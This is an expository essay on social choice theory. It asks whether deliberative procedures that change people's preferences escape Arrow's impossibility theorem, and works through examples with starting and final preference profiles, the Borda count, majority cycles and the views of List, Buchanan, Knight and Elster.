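# Do procedures that change people's preferences escape Arrow's theorem?

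## What does Arrow's theorem say, and what does it hold fixed?

Arrow's theorem is a result in social choice theory, which studies how a group can reach a collective decision from its members' preferences. The economist Kenneth Arrow set it out in his 1951 book, *Social Choice and Individual Values*. Roughly, he showed that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet all five of his conditions, each of which looks modest on its own.

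Some procedures for making group decisions change people's preferences as well as combining them. When juries argue or committees bargain, for example, members often finish with different preferences from the ones they started with. Scholars disagree about whether Arrow's theorem applies to such procedures, and their disagreement depends on exactly what Arrow proved and what he assumed.

### A majority cycle

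Three people have to rank three options, A, B and C, and their rankings from best to worst are these:

- Person 1: A, B, C
- Person 2: B, C, A
- Person 3: C, A, B

A list like this, with one ranking for each person, is a profile. Each ranking covers all the options and contains no cycle.

Majority rule compares the options two at a time and ranks one above another when more people prefer it. Persons 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B. Persons 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C. But persons 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A. This is called a majority cycle, and whichever option the group picks, two of the three people prefer another.

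The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in 1785. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, the 1950 article in which Arrow first published the theorem, opens with the same case. Arrow thought the paradox had occurred in recent Congresses, which considered giving no federal aid to schools, aid to public schools only, or aid to both public and parochial schools.

Other rules never produce a cycle. The best known is the Borda count, named after Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda. With three options, each person's favourite gets two points, their second choice gets one and their last gets none, and the totals give the social ranking. Mackie (2006), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory By Democratic Theory*, gives an example with 100 voters. Forty rank the options ABC, 35 rank them CBA and 25 rank them BCA. A has the most first places, but 60 people rank it last.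 The Borda totals are 80 for A, 125 for B and 95 for C, so the social ranking is BCA. Majority rule gives the same order in this case.

In the three-person cycle, every option gets three points, so the Borda count ranks them as tied. A tie is a consistent ranking, but the Borda count violates one of Arrow's five conditions.

### The five conditions

Before Arrow, writers on voting mostly examined particular rules. Arrow started from properties that one might want a rule to have and asked which rules have them all. He studied social welfare functions, and in 1950 he defined a social welfare function as a "process or rule" that gives a social ranking for each set of individual rankings. He allowed ties in both the individual and social rankings. For simplicity, the examples here leave ties out of the individual rankings, as List (2017) does in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*.

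The conditions have changed a little since 1950, when two others stood in the place of weak Pareto. In the form now standard they are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule gives a result for every possible profile. Three options allow 13 rankings if ties count, so three people can produce 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, and the rule needs an answer for each.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete ranking without cycles. Majority rule fails here, because of the profile above.
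- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the social ranking puts x above y. A rule that always ranked the options alphabetically would break this condition whenever everyone preferred B to A.
- Independence: the social ranking of x and y depends only on how individuals rank x against y. Majority rule meets this condition, since a vote between A and C takes no account of where anyone puts B.
- Non-dictatorship: no one person's strict preferences prevail in every profile. A rule that simply copied person 2's ranking would break it.

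Independence causes the most confusion, and it is the condition that rules out the Borda count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this by comparing the cycle with a second profile, in which person 1 ranks the options BAC, person 2 CAB and person 3 BCA. As in the first profile, person 1 prefers A to C and the other two prefer C to A. Only the position of B has changed. But the Borda totals are now two for A, four for B and three for C, so the count ranks C above A, whereas it tied them in the first profile. Majority rule ranks C above A in both profiles.

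In Arrow's sense, a dictator is someone whose strict preferences always agree with the social ranking, and such a person need not have any power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Zelig, who sits on a committee of three and adopts the preferences of whoever sits nearest. The committee votes by majority. Whenever Zelig prefers x to y, his neighbour does too, so x wins. Zelig is therefore a dictator by Arrow's definition, even though he only copies his neighbour. The example depends on restricting the domain to profiles in which two members agree. Under an unrestricted domain, a dictator also gets his way when everyone else has the opposite preference, which is much closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

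### The theorem and why it holds

Arrow's theorem is that, if there are at least three options and a finite number of people, no social welfare function satisfies unrestricted domain, social ordering, weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship together. With only two options, majority rule satisfies all five conditions.

Arrow's 1950 proof for two people and three options is short enough to follow in full if the individual rankings have no ties. Suppose the rule ranks A above B for some pair of rankings in which person 1 prefers A to B and person 2 prefers B to A. By independence, it must then rank A above B whenever the two people disagree in this way, wherever they rank C.

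Take the profile in which person 1 has ABC and person 2 has BCA. The rule puts A above B, as just supposed, and B above C by weak Pareto, because both people prefer B to C. By social ordering, it must then put A above C, although person 2 prefers C to A. So person 1 also prevails on A against C and, by independence, does so in every profile where person 1 prefers A to C and person 2 prefers C to A.

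The same argument works again. Suppose person 1 ranks the options BAC and person 2 ranks them CBA. Both prefer B to A, so B goes above A. A goes above C by the previous step. Hence B goes above C, and person 1 has won another pair. Three more steps of this kind cover the remaining cases and show that person 1 is a dictator.

Non-dictatorship therefore means the rule can never follow person 1's preference over person 2's and, by the same reasoning, can never follow person 2's over person 1's. Whenever they disagree about a pair, the rule must rank the two options as tied. This leads to a contradiction if person 1 has the ranking ABC and person 2 has the ranking CAB. Both prefer A to B, so the rule ranks A above B. They disagree about B and C, so those two tie, which puts A above C. But they also disagree about A and C, so those two must tie as well.

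This proof uses all five conditions. Unrestricted domain is the easiest to overlook because its only role is to allow each new profile introduced in the proof.

Any rule in actual use must therefore break at least one condition, and List describes the consequences of breaking each. A rule that breaks unrestricted domain does not work for every pattern of disagreement. One that breaks social ordering may produce a cycle or an incomplete ranking. One that breaks weak Pareto sometimes overrules a unanimous group. One that breaks independence is less transparent and may reward people for misreporting their rankings, and one that breaks non-dictatorship is undemocratic. Arrow first defended social ordering as part of what it means to choose rationally, and later because he thought a choice should not depend on the path taken to it.

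In 1950, Arrow kept the other conditions and concluded that the range of individual rankings should be restricted. He wrote that people's social norms would have to be similar enough to prevent the difficulty.

### What Arrow held fixed

It is common to hear that Arrow took preferences as fixed, and the phrase can mean several things.

Arrow's theorem holds preferences fixed within each profile, but it doesn't assume that anyone knows them beforehand or that people could not have wanted something else. Arrow wants to find a rule before learning what people want, which is why he demands an answer to every profile. He also required that citizens be "free to choose, by varying their values, among the alternatives available". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the profiles as something like possible worlds, in which the same people face the same options but have different tastes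 and values. Nobody changes their mind as the proof above moves through a string of profiles, because each profile is a separate supposition about what the two people might have preferred.

Talk of changing preferences has caused trouble from early on. Ian Little, an economist who reviewed Arrow's book in 1952, objected that if tastes change, we may expect a new social ranking but have no reason to demand that it resemble the old one in any particular way. His complaint is best read as an objection to conditions such as independence, which tie the result for one profile to the result for another. It does not challenge the idea of a rule that gives a result for each profile.

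Arrow's theorem holds the options and the people fixed. Its independence condition concerns cases in which the options stay the same and the preferences differ. Arrow blurred this with his illustration of the condition, an election in which a candidate dies after the voters have handed in their lists. He argued that the survivors should be ranked as if the dead candidate had never been listed. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, it is natural to suppose that everyone's preferences stay the same in this story while the set of available candidates shrinks.

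The remaining assumption is that people's values stay fixed while the group decides. In the first chapter of his 1951 book, in a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Arrow set aside what he called the game aspects of social choice. He then simplified further by taking individual values as data, "not capable of being altered by the nature of the decision process itself". He called this the standard view in economic theory and in the classical liberal creed, but conceded that some economists had called the assumption unreal, naming Thorstein Veblen, J. M. Clark and Frank Knight.

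He made it anyway because, he wrote, if the method of choice can affect people's values, it becomes much harder to know what it means for one method to be preferable to another. Suppose the three people in the cycle talk before they vote, and person 3 is persuaded that A is better than C and changes from CAB to ACB, while the others keep their rankings. A now beats both B and C, and B beats C, so majority rule gives the ranking ABC instead of a cycle. A is the clear winner if we judge by the preferences people hold at the end, but if we judge by the ones they started with, two of the three would rather have C.

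If person 2 had changed instead, from BCA to CBA, the cycle would also have disappeared, and C would have won.

So a procedure that changes minds involves two profiles where Arrow's framework has one. Starting preferences are people's rankings before the procedure begins, and final preferences are their rankings when it has finished changing them. List draws the same line in what he calls the mixed model of democracy, in which people first deliberate and then vote, and the voting rule receives only their post-deliberation preferences. Each of Arrow's conditions can now apply to either profile, and the two readings can come apart. If everyone starts out preferring A to B and ends up preferring B to A, a result that puts B on top respects unanimity at the end and violates it at the beginning. (Whether a condition is reasonable when it refers to starting preferences is a further matter.)

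There are three answers to whether such procedures escape the theorem. The first is that they lie outside it, because Arrow assumed that the process of deciding does not change people's values. The second is that they lie inside it, because a procedure that always reaches a result still assigns one to each profile of starting preferences, even if those preferences change along the way. The third is that they avoid the theorem's conclusion only when they narrow the range of final preferences, so that the voting rule is never applied to profiles like the cycle.

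## Does every procedure that ends amount to a social welfare function?

When a committee talks before it votes, the discussion acts as a transformation function T, which assigns a profile of final preferences to each profile of starting preferences. The voting rule f then turns the final preferences into a result. If people start with the profile P, they finish with T(P), and the result is f(T(P)).

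Together the two steps make a single rule, the composed procedure F(P) = f(T(P)). In the earlier example, person 3's change of mind removed the majority cycle, and majority rule then gave the ranking ABC. So F assigns ABC to that starting profile, and the change of mind is one of the steps from the profile to the ranking.

If F gives a ranking for every possible starting profile, then F is a social welfare function that meets unrestricted domain and social ordering. By Arrow's theorem, with three or more options, F must break at least one of weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship, where these conditions now refer to starting preferences. Arrow's proof does not depend on how a rule reaches its results, so the rule could involve a month of argument, provided that each starting profile has a definite result.

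### What the procedure has to do

The procedure has to reach a result from every starting profile, and some discussions do not. *Group communication and the transformation of judgments* (List 2011) describes people sitting around a circular table, each of whom adopts the opinions of the neighbour on the right. If three people with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB do this, each ranking moves one seat each round, and after three rounds everyone has their original ranking back. If the rule is that they talk until nobody changes their mind, they will talk forever, so F has no result for this profile and violates unrestricted domain.

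The chair could stop the discussion after one round. The procedure would then always end, but it might not produce a ranking. In the example, all three people have changed their minds, but the group still contains one person with each of the same three rankings. Majority rule therefore still produces a cycle, so this time F violates social ordering.

Many committees only want to choose one option and never rank the rest. Their composed procedure is a social choice function, and Arrow's theorem does not apply to it directly. (A related result, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, deals with rules of this kind and with the scope they leave for strategic voting.)

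The starting rankings must also determine the result by themselves. List calls this assumption functionality, and it fails if chance, people's reasons or newly invented options affect where the discussion goes. A procedure amounts to a social welfare function if it ends in a ranking from every starting profile and its result depends only on those starting rankings.

### When everyone ends up agreeing

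Some advocates of discussion have hoped that it would make voting unnecessary. In 1986 the political theorist Jon Elster summed up their view that a rational discussion "would tend to produce unanimous preferences", leaving nothing to aggregate. List calls this the purely deliberative model, because discussion leads directly to a decision, whereas in his mixed model people deliberate and then vote. He considers the pure model unrealistic, since very few organisations decide everything by consensus. The Quakers are the usual example of one that does.

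Suppose a discussion always ends in complete agreement. This is the most favourable case for the idea that discussion escapes Arrow's theorem, because the final rankings never conflict. For each starting profile P, everyone finishes with the same ranking, g(P). But a rule that assigns one ranking to each starting profile is a social welfare function. A vote at the end only confirms g(P), so F and g are the same rule. As List puts it, the problem of changing opinions "formally collapses" into the problem of aggregating them.

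Which of Arrow's conditions the group gives up depends on how it comes to agree. Suppose first that the members always talk until they all adopt the Borda ranking of the starting profile, with ties broken alphabetically. Here are the Borda totals for a group of five with two different starting profiles:

| Starting profile | A | B | C | Ranking everyone adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people ABC, 2 people BCA | 6 | 7 | 2 | BAC |
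| 3 people ABC, 2 people BAC | 8 | 7 | 0 | ABC |

In both profiles, the same three people prefer A to B and the same two prefer B to A. The profiles differ only in whether those two people put C above or below A. But the group agrees to rank B above A in one case and A above B in the other, so the composed procedure breaks independence with respect to starting preferences.

The procedure meets the other four conditions. It produces a ranking from every starting profile. Weak Pareto holds because, if everyone starts out preferring x to y, each person gives x more points than y. Nobody is a dictator, because the count treats everyone alike and any of the five could be on the losing side when A is compared with B.

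Breaking independence can let people gain by misstating their rankings. Suppose the discussion uses the rankings people announce, and the true profile is the one in the first row. If one of the three people with the ranking ABC announces ACB instead, B loses a point and C gains one. A and B then tie on six points, and the alphabetical tie-break puts A first. The group now agrees on ABC, which is the dishonest member's true ranking. List warns that, in discussion generally, someone may gain by misstating their opinion if people's final views on one question depend on what others think about another.

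Suppose instead that everyone always adopts person 1's starting ranking. Weak Pareto holds, because a preference that everyone shares is also person 1's. Independence holds too, because the final ranking of x and y depends only on how person 1 ranks those two. But person 1 is a dictator. If person 1 begins with ABC and the others begin with CBA, the group unanimously finishes with ABC. List uses the term "opinion leader function" for a discussion in which each person adopts the opinions of some fixed individual. It could describe a group with one very persuasive member, or indoctrination or propaganda.

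List shows that if a discussion always ends in consensus and meets a few other conditions, everyone must follow the same leader. The discussion must accept every starting profile, leave everyone with consistent opinions, preserve any complete agreement that already exists, and treat each pair of options separately, as independence does.

For rankings, we can derive this from Arrow's theorem by showing that weak Pareto follows from List's conditions. Suppose everyone prefers A to B at the start but disagrees about C. Compare this with a second profile in which everyone has the ranking ABC. People who already agree completely keep their ranking, so in the second profile the group finishes with A above B. Everyone's preference between A and B is the same in both profiles, so by independence the group must also finish with A above B in the first. The same reasoning works for any pair, which gives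 weak Pareto. The procedure therefore meets every condition in Arrow's theorem except non-dictatorship, so someone must be a dictator. List finds this ironic because people often propose consensus as a solution to the aggregation problem.

A procedure can also guarantee agreement by bringing everyone to a ranking chosen in advance, say ABC, whatever they thought before. Independence holds because the result never changes. Nobody is a dictator, since anyone who starts out preferring B to A is overruled. But the procedure violates weak Pareto, because it puts A above C even when everyone starts with CBA and so prefers C to A.

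A successful inquiry into a question with one right answer could have this pattern, even though it sounds like brainwashing. *A model of deliberative and aggregative democracy* (Perote-Peña and Piggins, 2013) describes a discussion of roughly this sort. It treats rankings as beliefs about which options are better and assumes that one ranking is correct. People talk in groups, and when members of a group disagree about a pair of options, those with the correct belief persuade the rest. The "cost of persuasion" determines how much two people's rankings can differ if they are to share a group.

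Suppose the correct ranking is ABC and at least one person starts with each of the six possible rankings. When persuasion takes little effort, people can share a group if they disagree about at most two of the three pairs. One group might contain everyone who starts with ABC, ACB or CAB. They all correctly believe that A is better than B, and someone in the group is right about each of the other pairs, so they all leave with ABC. The remaining people, who start with CBA, BCA or BAC, form the other group. They come to agree that A and B are both better than C, but none of them believes that A is better than B, so they leave with BAC. In the second round they join the people who hold ABC, who persuade them that A is better than B. Everyone finishes with ABC, however many people held each ranking at the start.

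This is nearly the procedure with a preset ranking, but it doesn't break weak Pareto. Someone holds each of the six rankings at the start, so there is no pair on which everyone agrees and no unanimous preference to overrule. Perote-Peña and Piggins describe this as a slight restriction of the domain, but it removes every starting profile in which weak Pareto could fail. The restriction also matters to how the model works, because persuasion requires disagreement. If everyone began with the same mistaken belief, nobody would correct it.

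### What reaches the vote

People still disagree at the end of most discussions, so the voting rule f has to combine their differing preferences. Because f receives only the final preferences, the profiles that matter are the ones T can produce, called the range of T.

If the range contains every profile, the vote is no easier than it would have been without the discussion, however much people change their minds. The voting rule still needs a result for every profile, and Arrow's theorem applies to f in full. One round at the circular table is a discussion of this kind. Any profile can result from it, because moving the rankings back one seat gives a starting profile that leads there.

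Even a much smaller range may not help. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a typical proof of a theorem like Arrow's needs unrestricted preferences over only three of the options. Suppose a group has five options, A to E, and discussion always convinces everyone that D is second worst and E is worst, but doesn't narrow their views on A, B and C. Leaving ties aside, each person now has six possible final rankings instead of 120. The impossibility remains, because people can still rank A, B and C in any way.

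According to List, the political theorist David van Mill argued in 1996 that a fairly open discussion might leave people with preferences to which the impossibility results still apply. Rules strict enough to prevent this might undermine the freedom and equality that make the discussion's outcome legitimate.

But sometimes a small change is enough. With three people, three options and no ties, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and majority rule produces a cycle in only 12 of them. Imagine a committee that discusses the options only in those 12 profiles, so that nobody changes their mind in the other 204. In these discussions, person 1 always persuades person 2 to adopt person 1's ranking. Two of the three people then have the same ranking, so majority rule gives that ranking.

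No profile that reaches the vote produces a cycle, so social ordering holds. Majority rule always meets weak Pareto and independence. Nobody is a dictator, since each person is outvoted in some of the profiles that reach the vote. With respect to final preferences, the committee therefore meets every condition except unrestricted domain.

Perote-Peña and Piggins give a more elaborate example for the case where persuasion is harder and people can share a group only if they disagree about at most one pair. Suppose again that ABC is the correct ranking and that at least one person starts with each of the six rankings. People with the same favourite talk first. Those who put A first finish this round with ABC, those who put B first with BAC, and those who put C first with CAB. Next, the people with ABC and BAC talk, since both groups put C last, and they all finish with ABC. The people with CAB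 disagree with them about two pairs, which is too many for persuasion to work, so the discussion ends with some people holding ABC and the rest holding CAB.

The result now depends on the voting rule. If most people started with C on top, most will finish with CAB, and majority rule will wrongly choose C. Perote-Peña and Piggins instead use the antiplurality rule, which chooses the option that the fewest people rank last. Nobody who holds ABC or CAB ranks A last, so A always wins. Among the rules they consider, which all score options by their positions in people's rankings, only this one guarantees the correct choice after this discussion.

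Many other kinds of discussion could narrow the range of preferences enough for a good voting rule to exist. Of these, theorists of democracy write most about the kind that would leave people with single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options can be lined up so that each person likes them less the further they lie from that person's favourite.

### Why everyone counts as a dictator after a consensus

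Strictly speaking, the voting rule violates non-dictatorship if discussion always ends in complete agreement.

If any member of the group finishes the discussion preferring x to y, so does everyone else, and a rule that meets weak Pareto must put x above y. Each member's final preferences therefore prevail in every profile that the vote can receive. That is all Arrow's definition of a dictator requires, so a group of five has five dictators. Two people could not both be dictators under an unrestricted domain, because in some profiles they would have opposite preferences.

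The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Zelig shows why this is harmless. Zelig counts as a dictator only because he copies his neighbour. After a consensus, everyone is in a similar position, always on the winning side because nobody disagrees with them when the vote is held.

The same article quotes a 1986 remark by Aanund Hylland about theories that consider only a single profile. In such a theory, a dictator may be someone who "simply turns out to be on the winning side on all issues", and the process may still be perfectly democratic.

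List is right that Arrow's theorem does not technically apply to unanimous preferences, because the domain is restricted. But of the remaining conditions, the voting rule meets social ordering, weak Pareto and independence and still fails non-dictatorship, though in a sense that need not worry anyone.

A group that always agrees on the Borda ranking and a group that always follows person 1 both bring unanimous profiles to the vote. In both groups, everyone counts as a dictator with respect to final preferences, so the non-dictatorship condition cannot distinguish a compromise from submission to a leader when applied to those preferences. Starting preferences do distinguish them, because each person's starting ranking can affect the result under the Borda procedure, whereas if everyone follows person 1, the others' starting rankings have no effect.

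### Inside and outside the theorem at once

When we looked at the preferences that reached the vote, the committee that talks only to avoid a cycle met all five conditions except unrestricted domain. But the composed procedure, which starts from the preferences people held before talking, gives a ranking for all 216 starting profiles. It therefore meets unrestricted domain and social ordering, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

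Weak Pareto still holds. When nobody changes their mind, majority rule respects any unanimous preference, and in the 12 profiles that produce cycles, the three people don't all agree on any pair. No one is a dictator, since any of the three can be outvoted by the other two when those two start with the same ranking. Independence must therefore be the condition that fails.

We can check this with the original cycle, in which person 1 has ABC, person 2 has BCA and person 3 has CAB. Person 1 persuades person 2, and the committee ranks the options ABC, with A above C. Now suppose person 2 starts with CAB instead. Persons 2 and 3 agree, so there is no cycle and no discussion, and the committee ranks the options CAB, with C above A. In both cases, person 1 starts out preferring A to C, and the other two start out preferring C to A. The committee's ranking of A and C changes only because person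 2 starts with B last instead of first.

The antiplurality procedure divides in the same way. The discussion leaves people with only ABC or CAB, and over those final profiles the rule meets every condition except unrestricted domain. Everyone prefers A to B, and the rule puts A above B. Independence holds because knowing which people prefer A to C, or which prefer B to C, is enough to work out everyone's whole ranking. Nobody is a dictator, because any person can finish the discussion with CAB while the rule puts A above C.

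The same procedure violates independence with respect to starting preferences. If six of nine people each start with a different one of the six possible rankings and the other three start with ACB, seven people finish with ABC and two with CAB. C is last for seven people and B for only two, so the rule ranks B above C. If the other three start with CAB instead, five people finish with CAB and four with ABC, so the rule ranks C above B. Yet everyone's starting preference between B and C is the same in both cases, since the three prefer C to B under either ranking and the other six start with the same rankings as before.

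Such a procedure can therefore fall outside Arrow's theorem with respect to people's final preferences, because the vote has to handle only some of the possible profiles. The theorem can still apply to their starting preferences, because the procedure as a whole has to handle every profile. If the procedure gives a ranking for each one, it must violate weak Pareto, independence or non-dictatorship with respect to the starting preferences, even if the vote satisfies all three with respect to the final ones.

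## Must Arrow's conditions hold for the preferences people start with?

If a procedure breaks one of Arrow's conditions for the preferences people start with, whether that is a fault depends on how much those preferences should count. People who change their minds for a good reason do not usually want the group to act on their old opinions, but people who were pressured or lied to have more reason to complain if it ignores those opinions.

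Unrestricted domain is the easiest condition to judge. A committee can't choose the opinions its members arrive with, so a procedure that has no answer for some starting profiles may fail when people need it. The gap doesn't matter if nobody would hold the missing rankings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people dividing a pie, each of whom is known to care only about the size of their own piece. They can use a rule that has no answer if someone wants less. But if the organisers narrowed the starting profiles by keeping out people with awkward views, those people would lose their say.

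### When everyone starts out wrong

Suppose five villagers have to rank three sites for a well, A, B and C. They all begin with the ranking ABC, because A is the nearest and they believe the water is clean everywhere. At the meeting, one of them opens a laboratory report showing arsenic in the water at A. Everyone moves A to the bottom, and the vote gives BCA. The result ranks B above A although everyone started out preferring A to B, so the composed procedure breaks weak Pareto.

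The villagers seem to have lost nothing. They wanted clean water close by before the meeting, and they still want it. Arrow thought that nobody could dispute weak Pareto except perhaps on a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want". Digging the well at A would deny the villagers what they want now in order to satisfy what they wanted before they read the report. Arrow's defence therefore supports applying weak Pareto to the preferences people hold when they decide, and gives no reason to apply it to earlier preferences that rested on a mistake.

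We could also describe the options more fully. Mackie points out that Arrow had people rank fully described states of society, including everything that anyone does alone or with others. If the descriptions include whether the water is clean, a clean well at A and a poisoned well at A are different options. The villagers always preferred a clean well at B to a poisoned one at A, so their preferences didn't change when they found out which options they had.

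This works when discussion corrects beliefs about facts, but discussion can also change what people value. Suppose the villagers all want at first to keep a neighbouring hamlet from using the well, but all decide to share it after hearing from the people who live there. They may have learned no new facts about the well or the hamlet, and their change of mind overrides a unanimous preference however fully we describe the options. The change may still be for the better. The economist Amartya Sen argued that even weak Pareto can be too demanding morally. The condition ignores people's motives and rights, and the hamlet might have a right to water.

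Scholars disagree about how often discussion merely corrects mistakes. In *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock accept that collective choice is occasionally a search for the truth, but they doubt that it usually is, or that conflicts of interest generally disappear once voters are fully informed.

### What people can learn from a third option

Under independence, a group's ranking of A and B cannot depend on what anyone thinks of C. But in a discussion, people's views about C can be evidence about A.

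Suppose three councillors are ranking designs for a bridge by the sea. A and C use the same steel, though A has a thicker coating and costs much more, and B is stone. Councillors 1 and 2 begin with ABC. Councillor 3 is an engineer, and her starting ranking could be either of these:

- CBA: she thinks the steel is sound and likes the cheaper designs. Her colleagues keep their rankings, and majority rule gives ABC.
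- BAC: she puts C last, and her colleagues ask why. She explains that the steel corrodes in sea air. They realise that this counts against A too, so they both switch to BAC, and the council chooses B.

In both cases, the engineer prefers B to A and her colleagues start out preferring A to B. Only her view of C differs, yet the council ranks A and B in opposite orders. This violates independence with respect to starting preferences, but the council was right to do it, because ignoring the corrosion would have led to a worse bridge.

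But the engineer can take advantage of this. Suppose her true ranking is CBA. If she is honest, the council chooses A, which she likes least. If she announces BAC and makes up the corrosion, it chooses B. In *Arrow's Theorem and Democratic Political Practice*, Pyne regards this as the main drawback of relaxing independence. Democracy is supposed to turn people's real preferences into policy, and he finds it paradoxical that people can improve the result by disguising their preferences.

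Mackie observes that strategic behaviour need not involve deceit. When Congress debated school aid in 1957, some supporters of desegregation said publicly that they would vote against a desegregation amendment in the hope of getting the aid passed. The engineer can't be so open, because her plan works only if her colleagues believe her. Persuasive lying can also have a larger effect than strategic voting, because it can change everyone's vote instead of just one.

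Even so, giving up independence for starting preferences seems to do less harm than giving up any other condition. The justification for independence is weak even in ordinary voting. In the American presidential election of 2000, it would have required the social ranking of George W. Bush and Al Gore to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was also on the ballot. Mackie reports that almost all the subjects in a set of experiments published by Davies and colleagues in 2006 rejected the condition. Giving it up does the most harm when members of a group cannot check what they tell one another, and the council could protect itself by asking a second engineer about the steel.

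### Experts and leaders

Suppose a hospital committee has to rank three drugs. One member is a pharmacologist who has studied all the trials, and her starting ranking always matches the results. She shows the others the evidence, and they follow her reasoning and adopt her ranking. In another hospital, the committee adopts whatever ranking its director starts with, without asking him why.

In both committees, one person's starting preferences prevail in every profile, so both have a dictator in Arrow's sense. The difference shows only when the dictator is wrong. If the pharmacologist misread a table and put a useless drug first, her colleagues could look at the table and correct her, whereas the director's colleagues would adopt his mistake. Arrow's definition can't capture this difference, because a profile contains people's rankings but not their evidence.

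The director's colleagues lose their say, and the committee loses a check on his judgement. Mackie describes the Condorcet jury theorem. If voters judge independently and are right more often than chance, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as their number grows. If five people independently compare two drugs and each has a 70% chance of picking the better one, a majority will pick it about 84% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the group is right only 70% of the time.

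Copying therefore makes sense if the leader is right more than 84% of the time, and a good pharmacologist might be. But the committee may also have to decide how much pain is worth enduring for an extra month of life. The pharmacologist's knowledge of the trials gives the others no reason to adopt her view on that question. If they adopt it automatically, violating non-dictatorship is a real loss.

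### Buchanan and Knight against Arrow

Buchanan rejected the idea that a group's decisions should form a consistent ranking. In his 1954 article *Social Choice, Democracy, and Free Markets*, he criticised Arrow for transferring properties of individual choice to collective choice. We can call people irrational if their preferences form a cycle, but a group has no preferences of its own. In a line from the article that the blogger DBx reproduces in *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan bases both voting and the market on a philosophy of individualism "which presumes no social utility". In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book, he and Tullock add that there is no reason to expect the results of group decisions to show any rational order, or to think such order desirable.

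The 1954 article also makes a separate argument about changing values. Buchanan took the description of democracy as "government by discussion" from Frank Knight, whom Arrow had named among the economists critical of assuming fixed values. Buchanan reasoned that if democracy is government by discussion, people's values can and do change while they are deciding. Their starting preferences are then provisional, and it would be odd to judge the final decision by them.

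Economists have some excuse for taking people's values as given when they study markets. *The Myth of Benevolence* describes an ideal competitive market in which each buyer responds to impersonal prices and is unaware of any social relationship. Even in this market, according to the chapter, people's values are only partly free of social effects. People in a meeting respond directly to one another, so taking their values as given is much less plausible.

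Knight's version of the argument covers more decisions than Buchanan's. Emmett (2020), in *James M. Buchanan and Frank H. Knight on democracy*, explains that for Buchanan, democracy as discussion occurs only when people make constitutional decisions. Knight thought that discussion also coordinates a society's norms and values. He also believed in independent standards for judging them, and hated Jeremy Bentham's claim that pushpin, a children's game, was as good as poetry. If some values are better than others, people can improve theirs by talking, and they have good reason to prefer the values they end up with.

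If it is a mistake to expect a consistent social ranking, as Buchanan argued, it is a mistake for final preferences as well as starting ones. Giving up social ordering also leaves a difficulty, because a group with a cycle still has to do something. Buchanan accepted this. Econlib (2013), an economics website, quotes a later essay in which he said that a stable result under majority rule would mean "the permanent imposition of the majority’s will on the outvoted minority". If majorities keep changing, people who lose one vote can win a later one.

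Mackie answers a similar argument by the political scientist Nicholas Miller. If cycles allow any minority to win, he says, they also allow results that almost everyone opposes. He gives an example with 99 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | ABC |
| 49 | CAB |
| 49 | BCA |

Suppose that 50 of 99 people prefer A to B, 50 prefer B to C, and 98 prefer C to A. If they vote on B against C and then on the winner against A, A wins, although 98 of them would rather have C.

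In 1990, Richard Pildes and Elizabeth Anderson made a different case for tolerating inconsistency. As Mackie reports it, they imagine a town that has to cut funding for schools, the fire service or the police. There are weighty reasons for protecting each, but the reasons are too different to measure on a common scale. Pildes and Anderson conclude that the town can choose rationally without a consistent ranking. Mackie replies that if people cannot compare two options, their rankings will have gaps, whereas a majority cycle comes from comparisons that people did make.

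Pildes and Anderson accept that inconsistent choices can be harmful or even unjust. But they expect real institutions to settle on one of the options in a cycle, and they suggest that citizens may then adapt their preferences to favour it.

### Why starting preferences still matter

Suppose the 99 voters settle on A, get used to it, and all come to prefer it to B and C. If we judge only by their final preferences, nothing has gone wrong, since everybody has their favourite option. Yet 98 of them originally preferred C to A, and they could have had C.

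Jon Elster called preferences like these adaptive. His 1983 book *Sour Grapes* is named after the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster asked why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good social choice if those wants have adjusted to what people can get. He distinguished adaptation from learning partly by whether the change would reverse. If the voters went back to preferring C as soon as it became available again, they had only adapted to A, but if they had tried both and still preferred A, they might have learned something.

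Adaptation is also a reason to be careful with starting preferences. People who have never had a chance of a good education may arrive at a meeting without wanting one. If the discussion shows them that they could have one, and they begin to want it, the discussion has undone an earlier adaptation, and their final preferences are the better guide.

Indoctrination is a harder case for anyone who looks only at final preferences. Suppose a government sends its citizens to camps, and everyone comes out with the ranking ABC, whatever they preferred before. A vote held afterwards respects their unanimous preferences and gives a consistent ranking, as it would after an honest discussion that ended in agreement.

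The camps violate weak Pareto with respect to starting preferences, as does any procedure that brings everyone to a preset ranking. But the laboratory report also violates it, and the report was harmless. A government could also satisfy weak Pareto and still indoctrinate people, by leaving unanimous preferences alone and changing minds only where people disagreed. By Arrow's theorem, its procedure would then have to violate independence or non-dictatorship, but the bridge council and the pharmacologist's committee did so too, for good reasons. A violation is therefore a reason to ask how people's minds changed, and the way they changed may be acceptable.

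Starting preferences also help with the problem Arrow raised in 1951, that methods become hard to compare if they change the values by which people judge them. Suppose either of two people could chair a meeting of the 99 voters. The first would persuade everyone to adopt ABC, and the second CBA. Whoever got the job, the voters would end up thinking that chair's result the best possible and the other's the worst. Their final preferences cannot settle which chair is better, because those depend on who gets the job. Their starting preferences are the same in both cases, and 98 of the 99 favour the second chair's result.

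This comparison needs starting preferences that give a clear answer. In the original three-person cycle they don't, since two of the three people would always rather have some other option. (Mackie thinks Arrow was worried about methods of aggregation, and did not have in mind argument that aims at consensus. But the same difficulty arises for both.)

### Telling good changes from bad ones

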